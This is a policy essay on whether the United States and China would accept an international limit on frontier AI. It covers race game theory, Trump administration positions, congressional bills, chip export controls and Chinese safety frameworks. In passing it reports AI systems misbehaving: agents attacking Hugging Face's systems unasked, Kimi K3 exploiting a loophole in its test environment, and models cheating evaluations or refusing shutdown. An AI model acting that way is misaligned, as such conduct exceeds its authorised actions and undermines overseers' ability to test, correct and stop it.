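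### Would a state that understood the threat refuse a ban?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think rivals would not race if they understood the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that understood this would want a treaty for its own survival. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war.

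Their argument relies on q being close to 1. If q and r are both 1, every outcome except mutual restraint is worth −90, and no state can gain by racing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Those odds correspond to q = 0.05, which gives the prisoner's dilemma above. They believe the evidence rules out such odds, but a treaty depends on whether leaders believe this too.

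Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a reason why even frightened leaders might race. A catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it, so once a rival is racing, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a player's decision. This holds in the worked example if r = q, meaning that a second racer adds no danger. Joining the race then saves a state (1 − q)L, however large D is. Tan infers that a smaller AI disaster would not stop a race.

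Tan assumes, though, that the race has already begun. Before it starts, fear has a strong effect. If q and r are both 0.9, a state gains only 2 points by joining a rival's race, but loses 80 by racing when the rival would have held back. It will hold back if it sees even a 2.4% chance that the rival will too. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger and governments come to agree with them, a ban would require very little trust.

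Even well-informed governments may not agree on how large the risk is. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Experts therefore disagree about whether the risk reaches 10%, which is roughly the level at which the worked example changes from one game to the other.

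A leader who expects to control the system has even less reason to agree. The example so far has assumed that if both states race and avoid catastrophe, they finish level. Suppose instead that one state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Without catastrophe, the race is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to that state. If it also puts r below about 4%, it prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, so it would refuse a ban even if inspectors could detect every violation.

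Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a leader who doubted the danger would probably not try to build superintelligence if the United States, China, Russia and other powers treated any attempt as a threat to their lives and were ready to use force. In the lower-risk case, racing alone gains a state 5 points, so an expected penalty larger than that would deter it. This could work against a small hold-out, but it does not address the objection that the United States or China might refuse to join. The coalition needs both as members, and threatening either with force would risk nuclear war.

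### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

All these incentives to race depend on V, the value of winning, and L, the harm from losing. Some advocates of racing think both are enormous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects their statements, including a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly. He expects the military advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons.

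For that to happen, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. It might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in an essay for a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, a state could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and even brilliant inventions would still have to be procured and produced. Espionage could also erode a lead before the leader could exploit it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if the winner could not dominate the others, they might eventually catch up.

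Fearon's case is stronger if the lead is a few months than if it is many years. Submarines and missile factories take years to build, and a rival would notice much of the work. But nobody has experience with superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about its military limits to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

The dispute matters for a limit because a lower value for the prize can encourage restraint as much as a higher estimate of the danger. If V falls from 10 to 4 and L from 20 to 8 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with q = 0.05 and r = 0.15, racing alone yields −0.7, which is worse than mutual restraint. If the rival races, holding back yields −12.1 and joining in yields −13.5. Each state therefore does better to restrain itself whatever the other does, although neither has become more afraid of AI. As with q, leaders act on what they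 believe, so they will still race if they wrongly think that a lead would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues warn that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

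## Would the United States accept a limit?

President Trump's government would almost certainly refuse an international limit on frontier AI. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He was repeating an existing position, since Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier. Shortly before Trump's speech, more than 20 national leaders had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China had signed the call.

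Opinion outside the White House is more divided. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would slow or ban frontier development, and most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

### The administration's reasons

Trump gave his main reason on 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He added that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Judging by these remarks, he values winning highly, expects to win and thinks catastrophe is unlikely. As in the worked example of the race between two states, a government with those beliefs would refuse even a limit that China accepted and inspectors could fully check.

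Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI talks with China, is more worried about losing the AI race. If China got far ahead, "nothing else would matter", he said on 8 September, and the large US defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." A Chinese pause that the United States could verify would answer that objection, but not Trump's.

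Chinese participation would not remove Bessent's other objections. He told a House committee that large AI companies might capture their regulators and stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown that also bound smaller rivals could protect the leaders' position, but it poorly explains a request that would restrain the largest developers first.

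In an October interview, which the Egyptian news site El Balad summarised, Bessent told executives who wanted a slowdown to slow their own companies. This overlooks the fact that a company that slows alone loses ground to its competitors, just as a country does.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, takes a milder position. He accepts that AI needs "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", the Associated Press reports, but he doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over other countries. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September, he said that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

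Trump sounded more cautious at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, though his policy hardly changed. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it" and manage its "bad elements". He had already said in September that "we can put guardrails", and in the APEC speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and promised not to allow it (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*).

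His government does restrict AI companies when it chooses to. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. So the administration seems to object less to government power over AI than to permanent rules, especially ones that other countries help write.

It has also encouraged other governments to regulate lightly. In August it persuaded all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, to accept the Carolina Principles, which the conservative website Townhall describes with approval in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026). The principles are not binding. They advise against new AI regulators and reserve new rules for demonstrated harms, which leaves little room for a ban on superintelligence, since nobody has built it yet. The dialogue Bessent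 has arranged with Beijing also involves no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

### The White House Accord

Instead of regulation, the administration offers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight that six companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies accepted dates for this work, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet.

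Companies can meet these deadlines without slowing down, because the accord does not limit compute or capabilities. Its auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If they find a fault, the company is supposed to fix it, but it does not have to stop training in the meantime. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord also does not specify what the auditors must test, and it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it.

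The accord could still be useful to a later limit. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the text allows for the measures to become law eventually, and the audits would give outsiders practice at inspecting frontier developers, which a treaty would need. The administration has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. The force's stated purpose, however, is to keep America leading the world in AI (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

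### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want much more regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The Sanders-Casar bill would go further than all three.

| Bill | Main effect on frontier AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
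| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced development until federal rules exist | In committee |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Outside review, but no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |

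The Sanders-Casar bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements, work with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). But the American pause would not depend on reaching those agreements first, so opponents could object that China would carry on.

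The bill's sponsors have already had to reconsider what they want to ban. Their summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and someone could argue that the best models already do. The bill as introduced covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). This definition is narrower, but a regulator or the parties to a treaty would still have to decide when a system met it.

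The SAFE AI Act is more relevant to pacing. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on inputs to development such as compute. If the United States and China agreed that their largest training runs could grow by no more than 50% a year, this clause would give Washington the legal power it needed to hold American companies to that figure. Hashim and colleagues add that the clause would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt development, but most of the act would take 18 months to come into effect.

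The draft is the only bipartisan bill of the four, with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Congress has struggled to agree even on much weaker measures. Eleven AI bills passed a House committee in the summer, but none had received a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

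Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should improve the prospects of stricter bills. But Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Until his term ends in January 2029, a binding limit would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

### What would remain after Trump

A president who wanted a treaty would still need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. With all 100 voting, that means 67, more than either party has held since the 1960s. The Senate has sometimes approved agreements that bound a rival equally. It approved the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, and the 2010 New START treaty with Russia by 71 to 26. But in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect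 small secret tests. A senator could raise the same doubt about secret AI training runs.

An agreement can avoid the two-thirds vote if both houses approve it by simple majorities, as they did with a 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. A president can also join some agreements alone, but then the next president can easily leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016 and has since left, rejoined and left again. Even Senate consent gives other countries limited assurance, since presidents withdrew from ratified arms treaties in 2002 and 2019 without asking the Senate. Chinese officials therefore have grounds to doubt that the United States would keep a promise for decades, much as American officials may doubt China.

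Money is another obstacle. Much of the $286 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025 was a bet on models that did not yet exist. A lasting ban would cut the expected return on that money and hurt chipmakers, builders and shareholders as well as AI companies. Gulf News reports that Trump has vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the industry. A later president might put it more gently but would face similar losses, probably larger after two more years of building. Pacing would cost less, because companies could keep selling their existing models and release better ones more slowly. That may be partly why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company could agree with Amodei's call to slow down.

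The armed forces also want capable AI and the freedom to use it. In February the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in a dispute over the restrictions the company wanted on military use of its models. A limit that exempted military systems would be easier to get through the Senate, but the United States or China could then continue frontier training by labelling it military. If the limit covered military systems, the Pentagon would have to trust that Chinese laboratories had stopped too.

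American politicians also use China as an argument against rules at home. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, opposed separate state laws on AI by warning that the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Trump has said that only China is happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. In The Straits Times's view, Bessent's September warning was aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

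This argument has some force against a long American pause but little against an audit requirement, which would hardly use up a lead of several months and a sevenfold advantage in compute. It is also weaker against a limit that binds China too, so politicians who have relied on it could support such a limit without contradicting themselves, provided they believed China would comply.

### What Americans would support

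In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). El Balad reports that in a Quinnipiac University poll taken after the accord, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47% wanted to slow it for the same purpose, and 19% wanted to keep the current pace or go faster. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found support for a slowdown, but very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

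When pollsters ask people who hold both views to choose between safety and the American lead, their answers depend on the question. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of keeping the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found that a majority supported stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But a Politico poll in September found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

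None of these results covers a limit that China also accepted. Support for one would probably be higher, since the United States would not have to give up its lead, but many people would doubt that China would honor it. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI.

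The closest evidence on public support for a treaty comes from a University of Maryland survey about lethal autonomous weapons, which gave people arguments for and against a ban on developing them. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a ban convincing, including that enemies might use such weapons while the United States held back. Even so, 74% favoured a treaty enforced by an international agency, with no significant difference between the parties. Frontier AI has many more civilian uses than autonomous weapons, so a limit on it might be less popular.

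## Why might China refuse to join a ban?

Chinese officials have often said publicly that they suspect Americans who call for slower AI development of wanting to hold China back. China might also refuse a ban because it trails the United States in AI, because of its economic plans, or because it dislikes foreign supervision, though the evidence for these reasons is less direct.

### A slowdown with chip controls attached

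On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that started the autumn's argument about pacing. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

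He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

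Amodei wanted that last step to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Tests before release could follow, and later perhaps a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he would support an agreement only if the parties could verify it well or if it were so limited that cheating would bring no overwhelming military advantage. He thought a full global pause unlikely.

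In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. He also called for action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, model theft and unauthorised distillation. He hoped these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

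Within a day, China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb China's AI, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the editorial also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. On Monday China Daily, also state-run, described the support of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk for pacing as a "coordinated play" to keep America dominant. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes China Daily as saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

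The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development, an indirect objection to the chip controls. His comments leave open whether China would accept a slowdown on other terms.

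It is less clear what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But KPBS reports that the ministry was replying to an American advisory on distillation, published a few days before the essay, when it accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. The hegemony remark may have been part of that reply.

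The Global Times also interviewed Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing requires China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company becomes more valuable when people see it as strategic infrastructure. A state newspaper chose these experts, but the commercial motive they describe is real, since Anthropic was preparing to go public.

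Anthropic also wanted the chip controls long before it wanted a slowdown. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He did not present the controls as a way to buy time for a treaty. A Chinese official who read the testimony and then the essay could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was more committed to the controls than to a slowdown.

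### Do the two demands conflict?

Amodei joined the demands because he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his fear that otherwise Chinese projects would take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if those projects succeeded. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that a large lead gives democracies "breathing room".

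As arithmetic this is sound. If the Americans lead by G points of capability and slow to u points a year while China advances at c points a year, the lead lasts

T = G / (c − u)

years. Take a lead of 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and suppose that both countries would normally gain 14 points a year. If the Americans slow to 7 and China carries on, the lead lasts 8/7 of a year, or about 14 months. If chip controls also slow China to 10 points a year, the lead lasts 8/3 of a year's progress, which comes to 32 months. Amodei's controls would more than double the time available for safety work.

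The difficulty in Amodei's plan is its third step, which needs China's agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, a state that is far behind will pause only if it fears catastrophe much more than an evenly matched state would need to. A wider American lead therefore makes China's agreement harder to get, even as it makes slowing down safer for the United States. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws a similar lesson from the same model, that the trailing state stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips does not have this effect. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing accident data with Beijing.

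Amodei responds, according to The Indian Express, that a wider lead would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. That could happen if Chinese leaders gave up hope of winning and preferred a treaty to permanent inferiority. But they might also act before the lead became permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Timing is also a problem, because Amodei expects the controls to work over three to five years, while the swarm he fears could arrive within one.

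The two demands are compatible as a policy for the United States alone, but they work against each other as an opening offer to China. They would conflict less if Washington promised to ease its export controls as China accepted limits that inspectors could check. NDTV quotes Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai as saying that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and take Chinese companies off its trade blacklist. But chips sold to China as a reward for an agreement would also help it break that agreement.

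### From a ban on chips to a share of the revenue

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Under the first rule, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it didn't need a licence.

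In October 2023 the government closed that gap by dropping the data-exchange test. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,400. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20 as well, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. By August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, a far better chip with a score of about 15,800, for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case. The government still bars sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them.

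Beijing has avoided buying H200s so that its own chip industry can develop, NDTV reports. The choice makes sense because its supplier has cut off a product and restored it within months. Washington also weakened its claim that the controls exist purely for security by allowing sales in return for a commission, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed the chips were dangerous in Chinese hands. Washington is evidently willing to trade chip controls for something it wants, so it could trade them for limits on AI in a treaty. But Chinese negotiators would have little reason to believe that the supply of chips would continue.

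A dispute over Huawei chips in May 2025 did similar damage. American and Chinese officials had just agreed in Geneva to calm their trade war when the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American export rules. Read literally, that covered a Chinese company using a Chinese chip in China. The department soon softened the wording to a warning about risks. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) reports that China's commerce ministry still considered the guidance discriminatory and said that it seriously undermined the Geneva consensus. If Americans objected that China might sign a limit and cheat, their Chinese counterparts would probably cite Geneva as a reason to doubt American commitments too.

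### Copied answers and scarce metals

Distillation is mainly an American grievance, although companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, including Claude and GPT. Anthropic went further and claimed that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's work.

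China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Many do, but that does not settle whether the Chinese companies had permission. The accusations support the belief in Washington that Chinese companies would evade a limit as they evade terms of service. To Beijing, they look like an attempt to criminalize a common method once Chinese companies had become good at it. NDTV notes that Chinese regulators have their own reason to act against one part of this trade, the resellers who give Chinese users access to Claude, because they send users' data abroad. A narrow agreement on such resellers might therefore suit both governments.

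China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, missiles and drones. Since the first US-China talks on AI, in May 2024, Xi Jinping has used this dominance to make Trump back down from triple-digit tariffs and to stop a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions. In a 2025 truce, China guaranteed supplies in return for lower tariffs. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV.

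This leverage reduces China's need for an AI agreement, since it can win some relief from American pressure without one. It could also strengthen an agreement, because China could cut off supplies if the United States broke a limit, and a treaty holds better when each side can punish the other. But either government might use the same threat in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan or tariffs, and cause the AI agreement to collapse.

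In October 2026 China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy the restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that one purpose was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

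The draft restricts exports but not training inside China, so it is not a step towards a ban. It does weaken China's complaint that controlling AI technology is mere containment, because Beijing now claims the same right. It would also give Chinese officials a list of sensitive technologies and practice in licensing them, both of which they would need to carry out an agreement. However, Chinese companies might need permission to show foreign inspectors how a restricted system works.

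### Would a freeze keep China second?

Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The United States would have to maintain that threat despite China's counter-threats, and a government that joined under pressure might leave as soon as the pressure eased. But their premise about China is plausible, because few governments would give up the chance to catch up in a technology that the American president has said decides everything.

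Whether a limit would keep China in second place depends on what it limits. Suppose the largest American training run uses five times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, and a treaty lets both grow by 50% a year. After three years, both are about 3.4 times larger (1.5³), so the ratio is still five to one, but the absolute gap has more than tripled. An immediate halt would also preserve the ratio. A fixed ceiling would let China catch up, because American training runs would reach it first and could grow no further.

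A ban on superintelligence alone would forbid a kind of system that neither the United States nor China has, and would leave China free to match the best models still allowed. That should make it easier for Beijing to accept than a pause on today's training, even though a ban sounds stricter. China would still have far fewer chips than the United States, so it could run fewer copies of an equally good model. But the chance for China to catch up would make the ban less appealing to American officials who want to stay ahead.

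Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of computing power to fall further behind Nvidia's, so China may lose more ground to the United States without a freeze. If Chinese leaders believed that forecast, they might want a freeze soon. If they expect better methods and domestic chips to close the gap, they have a reason to wait. The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed over the past few years, which is a reason to wait, but China's shortage of chips is a reason to seek an early deal.

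Being behind can also make the danger seem remote. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* Xu, whose company sells the chips those developers would need to speed up, also acknowledged a need for balance.

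His reasoning is flawed because a country that accelerates until it feels a risk may find out about it too late. Chinese systems have already started to misbehave. A US security company found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a paper warning that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. The Chinese government has also warned about loss of control. Xu's remark is therefore better evidence of the mood in one large company than of national policy. But it does describe a real problem for negotiators, who may have to persuade people to give up a technology before those people have seen its worst failures.

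### AI in every factory

The Chinese government wants AI to become a new source of economic growth. Its "AI Plus" policy aims to put the technology into every industry, from manufacturing to medicine and public administration. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for smart devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 70% of key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government with those targets would be reluctant to sign an agreement that sounded like an end to progress in AI.

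Most of AI Plus, however, does not need superintelligence. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts the policy with what he describes as an American quest for enlightenment, in which a general model suddenly becomes godlike. He says China prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with officials, but he is not an official himself. His contrast is also too neat, since Alibaba's chief executive, for example, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. Still, if Di describes the leadership's priorities correctly, a ban on superintelligence would hinder China's economic plan fairly little. Factories could still use AI to find faulty parts, and hospitals could still use it to read scans.

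A ban might even help China commercially. If nobody could build a much better model, buyers would care more about price, on which Chinese companies compete well. Kumari cites the measurement firm Larridin, which found that several Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models were still better at the hardest tasks, but a ban would stop that lead from growing.

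Open-weight models may give China a reason to refuse a ban. Chinese ones made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, a larger share than American ones, according to Kumari. Di sees open-weight models as a way to gain influence abroad and recommends subsidies, diplomatic pressure and sales at a loss to win over as many countries as possible. He compares this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Xi has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI and called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South.

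A ban on releasing powerful open weights would restrict Chinese developers much more than American companies, which mostly keep their weights secret, so Beijing could fairly call it one-sided. The safety case for such a ban is nevertheless strong, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Chinese developers reply that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A ban that applied only above a high level of capability would not affect most of the models China exports, at least until ordinary open models reached that level.

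### Inspectors and other people's rules

China might refuse a ban because of who would write and enforce it. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. The complaint fits Amodei's sequence, in which companies in democracies would probably settle their standards first and China would join later. The Council of Europe's convention has the same defect from Beijing's point of view, because China had no part in drafting it. Letting China help write the rules from the start would remedy this, but Washington would then have to accept those rules, and Trump has promised to reject global rules of any kind.

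There is less evidence on whether China would accept inspectors. Amodei recommends embedding independent monitors in AI companies, but CNA notes that China has not proposed this. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, which leave the state in control of who sees what. China's 2021 Data Security Law also forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval, and officials would probably want similar control over the records of a training run.

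Distrust of American technology would make access harder still. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. A ministry that fears American software will not readily give desks and passes to American evaluators such as METR, the California-based organisation Amodei suggests for the job.

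China does accept some international inspection. Since 1997 it has admitted inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they work for an organisation to which China belongs. But AI laboratories hold more commercial and military secrets than most chemical plants, so this is only limited evidence that China would accept inspection of its laboratories. American companies would also find equal access hard to accept. Anthropic, for example, refuses to sell its models to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, but a mutual agreement might require it to let a Chinese inspector observe the training of its next model.

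## What evidence is there that China would accept limits?

There is strong evidence that Beijing recognises the danger of people losing control of AI, fairly good evidence that it will restrain companies at home, and little evidence that it would join other states in limiting development. Chinese officials warn of the danger in public, and the state already decides when a company may release a chatbot. A government can do both without binding itself alongside a rival, so neither fact means that China would sign an international limit.

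### Official warnings about loss of control

China published its first AI safety framework in September 2024. A national committee on cybersecurity standards drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

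The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), two days after Amodei's essay on pacing and too soon to be a reply to it. The new version is more practical. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, notes that it discusses real cases of models that cheated in evaluations or refused to shut down. The framework also sorts risks into five grades and has an appendix on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

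These frameworks are non-binding guidance, but officials draw on them for national standards, which then shape the rules for each industry.

Xi Jinping's words carry far more authority. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that AI should always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But his speech put openness and innovation ahead of risk. In *Kimi and Xi*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, one speaker's first reading was that Xi firmly supported keeping AI open.

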